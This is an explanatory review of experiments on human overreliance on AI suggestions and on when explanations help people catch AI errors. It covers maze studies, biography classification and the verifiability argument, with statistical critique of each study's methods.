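In the second study, the researchers recruited 170 more people and showed them the AI's path as written directions beside the maze ("left, left, up, right, down"). They compared this group with the 170 people who had seen highlights in Study 1. Both groups had the same information about the path, but the written directions took much more work to use because people had to read each word and find the matching square.

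Overreliance was higher with written directions, by 1.63 in log-odds on both medium mazes (interval 0.56 to 2.78) and hard ones (0.69 to 2.57), which is about a fivefold difference in the odds. In an unplanned analysis, written directions did no better than no explanation on mazes of any size. On hard mazes, the estimated gap was only 0.13 in log-odds.

Of the five studies, Study 2 tests the account most directly, because it kept the maze, the suggestion and the path the same and changed only how the path was presented. Study 1 changed the difficulty of the maze, which also changed several other things. If explanations worked by giving people more information about the AI's reasoning, the written directions in Study 2 should have helped too.

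People with written directions did not accept more wrong suggestions than people with no explanation. This is some evidence against the rival theory that the mere presence of an explanation makes people trust an AI more, although with 85 people in each group the study could have missed a modest increase.

Written directions are also easier to misread. A person who loses their place halfway through a long list may decide that a good path hits a wall, or miss a wall that the path crosses. The written format therefore made checking less reliable as well as more work. Both effects make checking less worthwhile in the formula, so the result fits the account either way, but the experiment cannot show how much each contributed.

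Alternatively, highlights may work by making errors conspicuous, without people weighing costs and benefits. A coloured line running through a wall can catch the eye of someone who had no intention of checking, while a list of words cannot. Study 3 made the errors even more conspicuous, while Study 4 kept the display the same and changed the pay.

### Study 3: marking the illegal step

Vasconcelos and colleagues next asked whether some overreliance would remain no matter how obvious the AI's error was. They tried two new highlights on hard mazes. In the "incomplete" version, the line stopped where the AI went through a wall. In the "salient" version, the line continued but turned blue after the wall. Sixteen people saw the first version and 15 saw the second, and the team compared them with the groups of 85 from the earlier studies.

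None of the 15 people who saw the blue line accepted a wrong suggestion, so overreliance was 0%. The incomplete line also did clearly better than no explanation (3.34, interval 1.31 to 5.36). It may have done better than ordinary highlights too, but the interval included zero (1.48, −0.49 to 3.60).

The groups were very small. With three wrong suggestions each, 15 people had 45 chances to accept one. If 18% of all crowd workers would sometimes accept a wrong suggestion with a blue line, a sample of 15 would still have about a 5% chance of including none of them. This group's acceptance rate was exactly zero, which has log-odds of minus infinity, so the data can't be used to estimate how far below the other groups it lies in log-odds. The model's estimate of its difference from the suggestion-only group, 41.7 with an interval from 5 to 154, is therefore unusable as a measure of size.

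Adding participants would not fix another limitation. The line turned blue only when the suggestion was wrong, so after seeing one such case during practice, a participant could reject every suggestion with blue in it without looking at the maze. To draw the line this way, the software has to detect where the AI broke the rules, so it could instead withhold the answer or tell the AI to try again. The study shows that people act on a clear sign of an error, but it is weaker evidence about whether they will look for unmarked errors.

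In *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, Helena Vasconcelos proposed that researchers should design explanations that make the AI's errors easy to spot on hard tasks. Vasconcelos acknowledged that developers had few techniques for producing explanations that take much less work to verify than doing the task. The researchers could draw such explanations by hand for the mazes because they knew the right answers.

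### Study 4: larger bonuses

The fourth study had 114 new participants, all working on hard mazes. Half saw only the suggestion, and half also saw ordinary highlights. Everyone earned a bonus of $0.01 per correct answer in one half of the session and $0.50 in the other, in random order. The researchers added one more wrong suggestion so that each person saw two at each rate. With eight mazes at each rate, a perfect score earned 8 cents in one half and $4 in the other, as much as the standard payment for the whole session.

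People accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the bonus was larger. The difference was 0.93 in log-odds (interval 0.41 to 1.46), which divides the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion by about 2.5. Someone who accepts 60% of wrong suggestions would then accept about 37%. The fiftyfold increase in pay had a smaller effect than highlights, which reduced overreliance by 2.47 in log-odds in the same study (interval 1.72 to 3.36).

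This makes it less likely that highlights work only by drawing attention. Participants saw the same kind of display at both bonus rates, so they must have put in more effort when a right answer paid more. It is less clear what they put that effort into, because the researchers estimated the bonus's effect across all participants, including the half who had no highlights and could avoid errors only by working on the maze themselves. The larger bonus may have led people to check the highlighted paths more carefully, to solve more mazes on their own, or both. The account allows for all of these, but only more careful checking would show that rewards make explanations more useful.

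Each participant also experienced both rates. The researchers chose this design because people judge a reward against a reference point, and 50 cents seems generous next to 1 cent. A worker who sees only one rate may respond less to it.

### Study 5: what people would pay for an explanation

The first four studies inferred people's strategies from their mistakes. The fifth measured how much people valued an explanation. It used cognitive effort discounting, the method from *What Is the Subjective Cost of Cognitive Effort?* that adjusts the pay for the easier of two tasks until a person likes both equally.

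In the original experiment, people chose between repeating a hard memory task for $2 and the easiest one for $1. If they chose the easy task, the next offer for it was 50 cents lower, and if they chose the hard task, it was 50 cents higher. The size of the change then halved after each choice. After six choices, the offer was close to the amount at which the person had no preference between the tasks. They then had to repeat one of their chosen tasks, picked at random, for the pay offered, so they had a good reason to choose honestly.

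Vasconcelos and colleagues adapted this method for 76 people who had just practised mazes with the AI. The procedure was as follows:

1. The participant chose between a maze with only the AI's suggestion, for 100 credits, and a maze with the suggestion and an explanation, for 50 credits.
2. Choosing the explanation was meant to lower the next offer for it, and turning it down was meant to raise the offer.
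3. This continued for five choices.
4. The researchers subtracted the final offer from 100. The result was the number of credits the person would give up to have the explanation.

Half of the participants made these choices for highlights on easy and medium mazes, and they gave up 16.96 more credits on the medium mazes (interval 5.22 to 28.7). The other half made them for highlights and written directions, both on medium mazes, and they gave up 18.61 more credits for highlights (9.51 to 27.79). Both results agree with the account's predictions.

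The workshop paper gives the amounts behind these differences. People gave up about 27 credits for highlights on medium mazes and 10 on easy ones. The other group gave up 25 credits for highlights and 7 for written directions. A hundred credits were worth 10 cents on medium mazes and 5 cents on easy ones, so highlights were worth only about 2.7 cents per medium maze and half a cent per easy one.

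Vasconcelos and colleagues describe the procedure for changing the offers as a binary search, which halves the range of possible values with each choice, but their formula works differently. When a person turns the explanation down, the next offer is halfway between the current offer and 100. When they choose the explanation, the next offer is halfway between the current offer and the previous one, or zero if there was no previous offer.

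The formula works for the first choice. Someone who takes the explanation at 50 credits gets an offer of 25 next. But if they take it again at 25, the formula averages 25 and 50 and raises the offer to 37.5. Someone who would take the explanation at any price would see offers of 50, 25, 37.5, 31.25 and 34.4, and end at 32.8. Their measured value would be 67 credits, whereas a real binary search would give 98.

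The procedure also mismeasures less extreme preferences. Suppose a person values the explanation at 27 credits, so takes it whenever the offer is at least 73. The offers would be 50, 75, 62.5, 81.25 and 71.9, and the final figure would be 85.9. The measured value would be 14 credits, about half the true value. A binary search would have come within half a credit.

The formula may be a misprint, and the software may have done what the text describes. If the software used the formula as printed, the numbers of credits are unreliable and probably too low. But every condition went through the same procedure, so the error is unlikely to have created both differences, and the order of the results is probably right.

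It is also not quite clear what people were paying for. The choice screen offered the AI's suggestion with both options, so the difference in price should be the value of the explanation. But Vasconcelos and colleagues describe the 100-credit option as completing the task alone, and Stanford HAI describes a choice between working alone and accepting less pay in exchange for the AI's help. Participants who understood it that way would have priced the suggestion and the explanation together.

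Study 5 measured people's willingness to give up pay for explanations, which is different from overreliance. People gave up pay for highlights on medium mazes, where Study 1 had found that highlights did not clearly reduce the number of wrong suggestions people accepted. They may have been paying to finish sooner. But someone who planned to accept every suggestion would have little reason to pay for an explanation, so the people who paid probably meant to use it.

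### How strong is the evidence?

The researchers preregistered every study except the third, publishing their hypotheses and plans before collecting data. They report two small departures from these plans. The registration for Study 4 did not mention splitting the session into a low-bonus half and a high-bonus half, and participants in Study 5 practised with the AI's suggestions instead of alone.

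The first three studies share participants, so their results are not fully independent. Study 2 lists 340 participants, but only 170 were new, and Study 3 lists 286, but only 31 were new. The 85 people who saw highlights on hard mazes are in all three studies. If they happened to be unusually careful, highlights would seem more effective than they are in all three. Study 4 is the best check on this, because it found the effect of highlights again in 114 new people.

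Each person saw only three or four wrong suggestions. That is enough to compare groups, since 85 people with three each make 255 chances to accept a wrong answer. But with three suggestions, one person's overreliance could only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%, so the data show little about which people check or whether a person's habits change over a session.

Before the maze experiments, the researchers ran two preregistered studies with similar hypotheses, in which people answered questions about Wikipedia text with an AI's help. The easy version had one paragraph and the hard version had five, and the explanation highlighted the answer in the text. The effects looked small, so the researchers stopped well before reaching the planned number of participants and did not report the values.

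The researchers think that five paragraphs were not hard enough. In the hard version without explanations, at least 7 of 17 people in one study and 17 of 57 in the other wrote that they had skimmed, scanned or searched the text. The researchers' explanation came after the results, but it is plausible and fits the account, since an explanation saves little effort when a quick search finds the answer. Still, if the Wikipedia studies had found the predicted effect, they would have counted as support. To their credit, the researchers disclosed that the positive results come from a task they chose after a more realistic one had failed.

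In pilot studies, Vasconcelos and colleagues also found that small changes to the interface affected the results, including adding a progress bar, showing the total number of questions, giving the AI a name, telling people whether they were right and stating the AI's accuracy. They chose the most neutral option each time. Real products have many of these features, so the effect of highlights might be larger or smaller there.

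Vasconcelos and colleagues compare the mazes to games such as chess, where an AI could justify a move by showing how the game might continue. But those moves would prove little, since the opponent may play differently, whereas a maze path that reaches an exit without crossing a wall proves that the exit is right. The researchers say their results may not extend to high-stakes decisions (a mistake in the mazes cost a participant at most 50 cents), open-ended tasks or questions with no agreed answer.

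No other group appears to have published a replication of the maze experiments. The most similar study is *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025), in which 474 people either looked for the shortest path through a network or corrected spelling and grammar, with no, partial or full explanations. People with a high Need for Cognition benefited more from explanations, whereas the maze researchers had expected them to benefit less. Economists at two German institutions have registered a paid experiment, *AI, Complexity, and Explanations*, on how task complexity and AI-generated explanations affect people's acceptance of AI decisions. The registry lists it as in development, with an end date in 2030.

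*You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, by Zhang, Buchner and colleagues, challenges the difficulty result. It found that explanations reduced overreliance on easy decisions but not on hard ones. The explanations showed which features of a case had influenced the AI, and a reader cannot use those features to work out the right answer the way they can follow a path to a maze's exit.

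## Do explanations help more on hard tasks or on easy ones?

In the maze experiments, explanations clearly reduced overreliance only on the largest mazes, but in a 2024 experiment by Zhang and colleagues, they seemed to help only with easy decisions. The researchers had not expected this, because they thought people would make the easy decisions well enough alone. Much of the conflict comes from two meanings of "hard". A large maze takes a lot of work, but anyone who does the work can find the one right exit. The hard decisions in the 2024 experiment were hard because more than one answer seemed plausible, though they took no more work than the easy ones.

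### Guessing professions from biographies

The 200 participants read short biographies from the internet and decided whether each person was a teacher, professor, physician, surgeon or psychologist. They did nine biographies alone, then 19 more with an AI's prediction shown above the text. Of these participants, 97 also saw highlights on the words that counted most for and against the prediction. The highlights came from LIME, a program that removes words at random and estimates each word's influence from the changes in the AI's output. Participants earned a penny per right answer, got no feedback and did not know how accurate the AI was.

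The AI classified 14 of the 19 biographies correctly. The five it got wrong came from a pool of 14 misclassified biographies, and each participant had already classified the other nine without the AI. The researchers could therefore compare answers given with and without the AI for every biography in the pool.

They first tried asking people how difficult each decision was, but the ratings drifted as people came across easier or harder cases. They used disagreement instead. If *s* is the share of unaided people who gave the most popular answer, the difficulty score is

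*d* = 1 − (*s* − 0.2)/0.8.

With five professions to choose from, the most popular answer gets at least 20% of responses, so the score runs from 0, when everyone agrees, to 1, when answers are evenly spread. One biography describes a man who guides mathematics teaching in Shanghai and co-writes school textbooks. About 62% of people chose the most popular answer, which is 42 points above the minimum, so its score is 1 − 0.42/0.8 = 0.475. The easiest biography, of a woman who taught at an elementary school, scored 0.055, and the hardest scored 0.611.

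The table shows how often people gave the AI's wrong answer, with rates converted from the log-odds in the paper's appendix. The *p*-values compare the two groups that saw the AI's guess.

| Difficulty | Without AI | AI's guess only | Guess with highlights | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (3 biographies) | 4% | 21% | 13% | .141 |
| Medium (8) | 26% | 48% | 43% | .21 |
| Hard (3) | 51% | 74% | 77% | .585 |

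When Zhang and colleagues used exact difficulty scores instead of three bands, the effect of highlights changed significantly with difficulty (odds ratio 0.11, 95% interval 0.02 to 0.64, *p* = .039). In their model, the odds of accepting the wrong guess on the easiest biography were about 2.7 times as high without highlights as with them. The benefit of highlights shrank as difficulty rose and disappeared at a score of about 0.5. On the hardest biography, the odds were about 1.3 times as high with highlights as without them.

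This is weaker evidence than the paper's title implies. The rise in agreement over unaided answers did not differ significantly between the two groups in any of the three bands. The interaction was also not significant for how often people chose the right profession (*p* = .118). The researchers' model allows for differences between participants but not for peculiarities of individual biographies. With only three easy biographies and three hard ones, one unusual biography could skew the result.

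One of the hard biographies describes a woman with a psychology degree who had been a professor at Harvard for ten years. The AI's answer, "professor", counted as wrong because the dataset lists her as a psychologist. The researchers had tested the biographies on 12 volunteers to try to exclude those on which people would make the AI's mistake without seeing its answer. But in the main experiment, about half of the unaided answers to the hard biographies matched the AI's mistake, and only about a third were right. So some of the apparent overreliance here is people reading the text sensibly and disagreeing with the label.

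The two experiments hardly conflict on easier tasks. Highlights cut overreliance from 21% to 13% on easy biographies and from 20% to 9% on medium mazes, but neither reduction was statistically significant. The experiments do conflict on hard tasks, where highlights cut overreliance from 67% to 27% on mazes but had no detectable effect on biographies. The low end of the interval for the maze reduction is 0.89 in log-odds. For hard biographies, the estimate is an increase of 0.17, and its *p*-value implies an interval of about −0.4 to 0.8, so a reduction of even 0.89 is unlikely there.

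### Laborious tasks and ambiguous tasks

A laborious task takes a lot of work, but people can recognise the right answer once someone shows them how to get there. In an ambiguous task, people cannot tell which of several plausible answers is right, even after looking at all the information they have. Zhang and colleagues draw much the same distinction with the example of medical imaging, where scans are equally complex but the diagnosis is less clear in some than in others.

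An explanation can reduce the work of checking an AI's answer. A path drawn on a maze spares people the search, and they already know that a valid path can't cross a wall. When an AI guesses someone's occupation from an ambiguous biography, highlights might show that the guess rested on the word "Harvard", but a reader who doesn't know whether the woman is a professor or a psychologist can't say whether it should have. More effort doesn't help, because the reader has nothing to check the answer against. On the easiest biography, the reader knows that someone who teaches at an elementary school is a teacher, so any reason for "professor" looks wrong.

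People rarely needed help with the easy biographies in the pool. They chose the right profession about 93% of the time alone, but 78% of the time when they saw the AI's wrong guess and 86% when they saw the guess with highlights. The highlights therefore recovered about half of the accuracy lost to the wrong guess. This is useful where people must work with an AI anyway, and Zhang and colleagues suggest content moderation, where supervisors review large numbers of simple decisions. It is a smaller benefit than helping people with problems they find difficult.

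Ambiguity also makes doubting the AI more likely to reduce accuracy. Suppose that solving takes the worker from the earlier example no effort. If the worker is right 90% of the time alone, even indiscriminate doubt improves accuracy, because the AI is right only 80% of the time. If the worker is right only half the time, doubt helps only if they are more than four times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one, which people are least able to do in an ambiguous task.

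A single scale of difficulty probably can't explain both experiments, even though the formula for checking predicts that explanations help most at medium difficulty. A hard biography takes seconds to read, while a hard maze takes far longer to check. If only effort mattered, highlights should have stopped helping on the mazes before they stopped helping on the biographies.

A stronger objection is that the experiments used different explanations as well as different tasks. The maze path showed whether the AI's answer was right, while LIME's highlights only showed what had influenced it. Highlights might fail on hard mazes too. Explanations didn't help with Bansal and colleagues' LSAT questions, even though those questions had definite answers, so a definite answer is not enough by itself. But the task partly determines which explanations are possible. Nothing in an ambiguous biography could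 prove the person's profession, so no explanation drawn from the text could show whether the AI's answer was right.

Results from other laborious tasks fit this interpretation. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, people accepted fewer wrong suggestions when given full explanations in both the shortest-path and proofreading tasks, where they can largely check a suggestion against rules they already know. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) recommends different aids for simple and complex checks of AI answers against documents.

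### What knowledge of the subject changes

A task that is ambiguous to one person may be clear to another. A forester can tell what grows on a hillside from facts that most people couldn't interpret. If explanations help only when people have a standard to judge them against, they should help people more in areas they know.

In *Are Explanations Helpful?*, Wang and Yin (2021) compared a familiar task with a less familiar one. They asked 782 people to predict whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, and 561 people to judge whether the main trees in an area were spruce or fir. In a pilot, 83% of participants said they knew more about the first task. Each person judged 32 cases, first alone and then after seeing an AI's prediction, with either no explanation or one of four kinds. One kind, feature contributions, shows how far each fact about the case pushed the prediction up or down.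 According to Zhang and colleagues, this kind led people to rely on the AI more appropriately in the reoffending task but not in the forest task. In *Effects of Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, an extended version of the work, feature contributions kept their advantage on the familiar task even when the AI model was complex. On the unfamiliar task, many explanations had none of the benefits the researchers were looking for.

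The forest result fits the distinction. The reoffending result fits less well, because nobody can tell from a defendant's file what that person will do in the next two years. Read strictly, the distinction makes this task ambiguous, so explanations should have failed. Perhaps people don't need to know the answer if they have a view about which facts should matter, because they can then notice when the AI gives heavy weight to something irrelevant. The comparison is also loose, since participants only reported knowing more about reoffending, and the two tasks differ in much besides familiarity.

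*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) argues against Fok and Weld's view that explanations help only by letting people verify the answer. That is true only if the explanation directly reveals the truth about the case. Explanations can also be useful because they correlate with the AI's mistakes.

Suppose an AI that classifies biographies is right 90% of the time when it highlights a job title and 60% of the time when it highlights a place of work, and each happens in half the cases. A reader who is right 70% of the time alone should accept the first kind of answer and ignore the second. The reader would then be right 80% of the time without verifying any answers, compared with 75% for the AI alone. But the reader would have to learn the pattern, presumably from feedback, and participants in the biography experiment had none. So ambiguity makes it much harder for an explanation to help,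 but not impossible.

In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) tested an ambiguous task. They asked 47 trained tutors and 48 online workers without professional experience to judge whether a tutor's praise for a student was effective, meaning roughly that it was specific and credited effort instead of talent. Judging a response without the AI took about seven seconds. But even the two senior tutors who first labelled the responses sometimes disagreed, and a third expert settled those cases. Where the AI was wrong, unaided participants were also wrong about half the time, no better than chance.

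The AI was right on 80% of responses. Across both groups, people accepted about 71% of its wrong labels when they saw only the label, 72% when they also saw highlights and 77% when they saw written reasoning. Only the increase with written reasoning was significant (*p* = .004). Participants spent time on the explanations, taking between 10 and 13 seconds per response with one and six or seven with the label alone. They still caught no more errors, as one would expect if effort can't settle whether a label is right.

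The tutors accepted fewer wrong labels than the online workers, but they also rejected more correct ones, and their overall accuracy was lower (71% against 75%). Without the AI, the two groups were about equally accurate. The tutors' experience seems to have made them more sceptical without making them better at telling good praise from bad. The study is therefore a poor test of whether expertise helps people use explanations, though it does show that a professional background is not a reliable proxy for expertise.

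How difficult a task feels may also matter. Zhang and colleagues cite Alison Parkes's finding that people rely more on a decision aid when a task feels difficult to them, but that objective complexity does not have this effect. *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI* (2025) reports that overreliance rose sharply on difficult decisions in both the biography experiment and another with a different task and method.

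### Four combinations of difficulty

Most published experiments are hard to sort by type of difficulty. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found only one study that reported how clear-cut its cases were. According to the survey, people may not look at the explanation when a case is obvious, such as a university applicant with excellent grades. They turn to it when the facts conflict, which is when it is least likely to settle the matter.

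Researchers who measure task difficulty often don't say which kind they mean. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) cites one study in which explanations were less useful on harder cases and two in which they were more useful. These findings may not contradict each other, because a case could count as hard for being long or for being unclear. Raees and Papangelis also complain that researchers often ignore task difficulty when they measure reliance.

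None of the experiments above used a task that was clearly both laborious and ambiguous, although much professional work is both. A doctor may have to read a long patient history and still be unsure of the diagnosis. An explanation that pointed to the relevant entries would save reading time, but the doctor would still have to judge what they meant. Researchers could test such a case by placing the ambiguous biographies in long documents and highlighting the passages that matter. If the distinction is right, people would finish faster with the highlights but accept nearly as many wrong answers as they would without them.

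| | People can recognise the right answer | The answer is ambiguous |
|---|---|---|
| **Little work** | Small reduction in overreliance, because people make few errors to begin with. Evidence: easy mazes, easy biographies. | Little or no reduction, and persuasive reasoning may increase overreliance. Evidence: hard biographies, judgements of praise. |
| **A lot of work** | Large reduction if the explanation is cheap to check, and little if it isn't. Evidence: hard mazes and shortest paths for the first, LSAT questions for the second. | Time saved, but little reduction in overreliance. No direct test yet. |

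## What makes an explanation cheap to check?

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets people check whether the AI's answer is correct. For example, a line drawn through a maze lets people check whether an exit is right, but highlighted words in an ambiguous biography don't let them check whether someone is a professor. Fok and Weld think this difference accounts for most of the mixed results on explanations. They also think that learning how the AI arrived at an answer is useful for other purposes, such as finding faults in the AI, but rarely helps anyone decide a particular case.

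The cost-benefit account predicts what people will do when checking an answer takes a given amount of effort. Fok and Weld focus more on why some answers take much less effort to check than others. They treat verifiability as a matter of degree, so an explanation can help even if it doesn't let people fully verify the answer. For example, they expect that highlighting 90% of a path through a maze would still save people enough work to be useful.

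### Answers that come with a certificate

The model for an easily checked explanation comes from computer science, where a certificate is evidence that makes an answer quick to confirm. Suppose someone draws 50 dots, joins some pairs with lines, and asks whether three colours are enough to colour the dots so that no line joins two of the same colour. There are 3^50 possible colourings, about 7 × 10^23, and every known method of finding a valid one can become impractically slow as the number of dots grows. But anyone can check a finished colouring by looking at each line once, which means looking at only 100 lines if every dot is joined to four others.

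Showing a person a path through a maze saves them work in the same way, because they can check it by following one line instead of exploring dead ends to find it. The gap between finding and checking is much smaller than for colouring, since a search of a 50 × 50 maze never has to explore more than 2,500 squares, but it is still large for someone tracing routes by eye.

A valid certificate can't accompany a wrong answer, whereas most explanations can accompany a wrong answer as easily as a right one. If the dots need four colours, nobody can produce a correct colouring with three, however persuasive they are, so a careful reader who insists on seeing the colouring will never accept a false claim that three colours are enough. The reader checks the colouring against the problem itself, so they don't need to trust the AI or know how it works.

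A failed check proves less than a successful one, because a path that runs through a wall rules out only that route, and another may lead to the same exit. Fok and Weld call this one-sided verifiability. People in the maze experiments never faced this problem, because the researchers drew broken paths only for wrong exits. A real AI might sometimes choose the right exit and draw a broken path to it. The worker in the earlier example earns 10 pence for a right answer and has an AI that is right 80% of the time. If 10% of the AI's right answers came with a broken path, and the worker rejected all of those, the most a check could cost and still be worthwhile would fall from 1 penny to 0.6 pence.

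An AI that answers "there is no way out" needs a different kind of evidence. For a maze, it could highlight an unbroken stretch of wall that cuts the entrance off from the exit. For the colouring problem, nobody knows of a kind of short proof that would work for every set of dots that three colours can't cover.

Whether a path proves the AI's answer also depends on the question. Suppose a maze has three exits and the AI has to name the nearest. A valid path to one exit shows that it can be reached, but not how far away the others are. Fok and Weld conjecture that this explanation would not help people outperform the AI, but that showing the shortest paths to all three exits would. However, the three paths prove the answer only if the maze has a single route to each exit. If it has loops, the AI may have missed a shorter route to one of the exits it ruled out, and the reader would have to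 search for it or trust that the AI found the shortest paths.

### When highlights settle the question

Fok and Weld compare two explanations that look alike. In one, an AI answers that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the encyclopedia sentence that gives his birthplace. In the other, an AI classifies a film review as positive and highlights the reviewer's praise for the special effects and the engaging theme. But the reviewer then complains about the characters and concludes that the film was terrible.

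The sentence about Einstein is enough to confirm where he was born if the source is reliable, because the rest of the article is unlikely to contradict it. But a review's verdict depends on the whole text, so a reader who wants to be sure has to read the parts the AI didn't highlight, and by then they have done the task themselves. Studies of highlights can include both kinds of task, which may be why Haag's meta-analysis found no significant difference between types of explanation.

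Highlights that show what influenced an AI can fail in two ways. The film review is an example of what Fok and Weld call "plausible but wrong", where the AI makes a mistake for a reason that seems sensible. Cases like this lower the detection rate in the formula for checking. An AI can also be "right for the wrong reason". A reader who notices the bad reason may reject a correct answer, which is a false alarm. A reader who suspects the answer might still be right has to solve the problem from scratch to find out, so the explanation saves no time.

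Highlights work best when they expose an obvious mistake, such as a lung cancer diagnosis based on something outside the lung. Fok and Weld accept that these highlights have helped people in some studies, but think mistakes this clear are rare. They also suggest that when an explanation conflicts with people's intuitions, people often find it easier to explain the conflict away than to investigate it.

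Some answers depend partly on chance, as with the two identical loan applications that turned out differently, so no explanation can verify them. At best, an explanation can help people judge how likely each outcome is.

### What the reader has to know

Psychologists who study groups had a similar idea decades earlier. They wanted to know when one member with the right answer can convince the others. Patrick Laughlin and colleagues called such answers demonstrable, and Fok and Weld list their four conditions:

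1. The group agrees on a system of words or mathematics for discussing the problem.
2. There is enough information to reach a solution within that system.
3. Members who can't solve the problem know enough to recognise a correct solution.
4. The member with the right answer has the ability, motivation and time to demonstrate it.

Mathematical puzzles usually meet these conditions, unlike questions of taste. Laughlin and Alan Ellis found that on problems with a demonstrable answer, a group needed only one member who had it. Later research, summarised in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026), found that human teams can match or outperform their best member when they can identify the expert and demonstrate that a solution is valid. When they don't know who the expert is, they usually outperform only their average member.

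These conditions help explain why AI explanations fail in different ways. A defendant's file doesn't contain enough information to settle whether that person will reoffend. Someone who knows nothing about forests can't recognise a good argument that the trees in an area are spruce. The written directions in the maze experiment contained a complete solution, but in a hard-to-follow form.

The same explanation can also work for one reader and fail for another. In *What can AI do for me?* (Feng and Boyd-Graber, 2018), trivia experts and crowd workers played Quizbowl, a game in which each question appears word by word, with clues that get easier. Players can interrupt with an answer at any point, gaining 10 points if right and losing 5 if wrong. An AI could show them its best guesses with scores, highlight important words in the question, and display extracts from related texts. The experts knew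 enough to overrule the AI when it was wrong. The crowd workers interrupted more aggressively with its help, but were worse than the experts at telling good suggestions from misleading ones.

Laughlin's conditions cover the motivation of the person who demonstrates the answer, but not of the person who has to follow it. This matters with an AI because it can produce an explanation every time, but the reader may not bother to follow it. The conditions also concern how easily people recognise a correct answer, but don't explicitly require wrong answers to be hard to defend. People in a group can question a bad argument to see whether it holds up, whereas most of the explanations in these experiments were fixed.

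### Does an explanation have to describe the AI's reasoning?

Researchers call an explanation faithful if it accurately describes how the AI reached its answer, and many treat faithfulness as the main test of quality. *Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to survey 617 explainability papers from three major machine-learning conferences. It found that 56% of the papers claimed to evaluate faithfulness, while only 11% included a user study.

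Fok and Weld argue that for a single decision, faithfulness matters less than verifiability. A valid colouring of the dots is just as valid if the AI found it by luck. People often reach an answer by intuition and work out the argument afterwards, and others can still check that argument. By contrast, the full list of weights in a large linear model faithfully describes how it makes predictions, but nobody could use it to check one. The maze experiments involved no AI, so the paths described no reasoning at all, yet they reduced overreliance on hard mazes.

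Not everyone would call certificates explanations. Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argues that the accounts language models give of their output aren't explanations, because they don't accurately reflect the process that produced it. Moshkovitz and colleagues hold that an explanation presented as reflecting a model must be consistent with that model, though they add that consistency isn't sufficient. Both positions are compatible with using certificates, as long as nobody presents a certificate as the AI's actual reasoning.

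An unfaithful explanation can hide the AI's actual reason for a decision. Suppose a bank's AI refuses a loan because of the applicant's postcode, and separate software then generates the explanation that the applicant's debts exceed the bank's limit. A loan officer can confirm that the refusal follows the bank's rules, but won't discover that the AI would also have refused a neighbour with no debts. Fok and Weld acknowledge that faithful explanations are useful for debugging and audits, and may help people learn what an AI can and can't do.

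Faithfulness also affects what people can learn from a failed check. If the AI chose an exit by following a path through a wall, its answer is little better than a guess. If the software drew the path afterwards, the AI may have had a better reason for choosing that exit, so the broken path is much weaker evidence against its answer.

### Do earlier experiments support the theory?

Fok and Weld's main evidence is their table of 29 tasks from earlier studies. They marked five tasks as having explanations that enable verification, and those are the same five in which they credit explanations with complementary performance. If verifiability were unrelated to the results, the chance of this exact match would be 1 in 118,755.

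That figure is less impressive because Fok and Weld judged verifiability themselves, after the results were known, and their definition leaves room for judgement. In two of the studies, people answered multiple-choice questions about long texts with the help of written arguments. The table lists the arguments as verifiable in the study where they helped and as unverifiable in the one where they didn't. The designs did differ, since the successful study let people interact with the AI, but someone who hadn't seen the results might have classified both the same way.

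It is also unclear whether all five studies showed complementary performance. Vasconcelos and colleagues did not report testing whether people with highlights outperformed both the AI and unaided people. People with highlights probably did so on hard mazes, but people who saw only the AI's suggestion may have too, in which case the highlights only increased the gain.

Another of the five, *Human Evaluation of Spoken vs. Visual Explanations for Open-Domain QA* (González, Bansal and colleagues, 2020), supports the theory in one respect. In the study, 525 crowd workers judged an AI's answers to questions people had typed into Google. The AI took its answers from Wikipedia, and the researchers selected questions so that half of the answers were right. Participants could accept or reject an answer but couldn't give their own, and no group answered the questions without the AI, so the study didn't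 measure complementary performance in the usual sense.

People who heard only the AI's answer judged 57.2% of answers correctly. Those who also heard its confidence judged 68.1% correctly, and those who heard the supporting sentence from Wikipedia as well judged 75.6% correctly. So the supporting sentence helped beyond confidence, unlike the explanations Bansal and colleagues tested on reviews and LSAT questions. People given a whole paragraph judged 77.6% correctly when they read it and 70.4% when they heard it. Listeners can't skip ahead or go back over a phrase, so checking the same words takes them more effort.

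Even with the explanations that worked best, people accepted 30–34% of wrong answers, compared with 40% when they had only the AI's confidence. In one case, the AI was asked who the patron saint of adoptive parents is. It answered Saint Anthony of Padua and gave a passage that described him as a Portuguese priest but didn't mention adoption. González and colleagues attribute 60–65% of errors to plausible evidence that didn't answer the question. Many people therefore don't notice when a true sentence from a reliable source fails to verify the answer.

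The researchers had also removed questions that the AI answered correctly but with evidence that didn't support the answer. This made the task cleaner, but people would probably have rejected more correct answers if those questions had been included.

González and colleagues suggest that their explanations worked by giving people new information. Highlights in a review only point to words already on the screen, whereas a Wikipedia passage may contain a fact the reader didn't know. The Quizbowl players also saw extracts from other texts, so new information could account for their results too. In the two remaining studies, people interacted with a language model, which may also have supplied new facts. Of the five studies, only the maze study clearly can't be explained this way, because everything people needed was already in front of them.

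### How to test it more fairly

A fairer test would start with a written definition of verifiability and a systematic search for studies. Several people who didn't know the results would then rate how verifiable each explanation is, based only on the task and some examples, and the researchers would report how often the raters agreed. Someone else would judge the outcomes by a fixed rule and exclude studies that never measured how well people did alone.

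Researchers could also measure verifiability directly. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) criticises earlier work for not doing so and proposes a measure for language models. *Self-Organizing Agent Teams Learn to Reason Together* (2026) offers another, for teams of AI models. The researchers paired a correct solution with a wrong one to the same problem and asked ten outside models to pick the correct one. Across eight sets of problems, teams tended to outperform their best member by more on the sets where the judges chose correctly more often. To apply this to explanations, researchers would need human judges who see one answer at a time, since users don't normally get a correct answer and a wrong one side by side. They would also need to time the judges, because an explanation saves no effort if checking it takes as long as solving the task.

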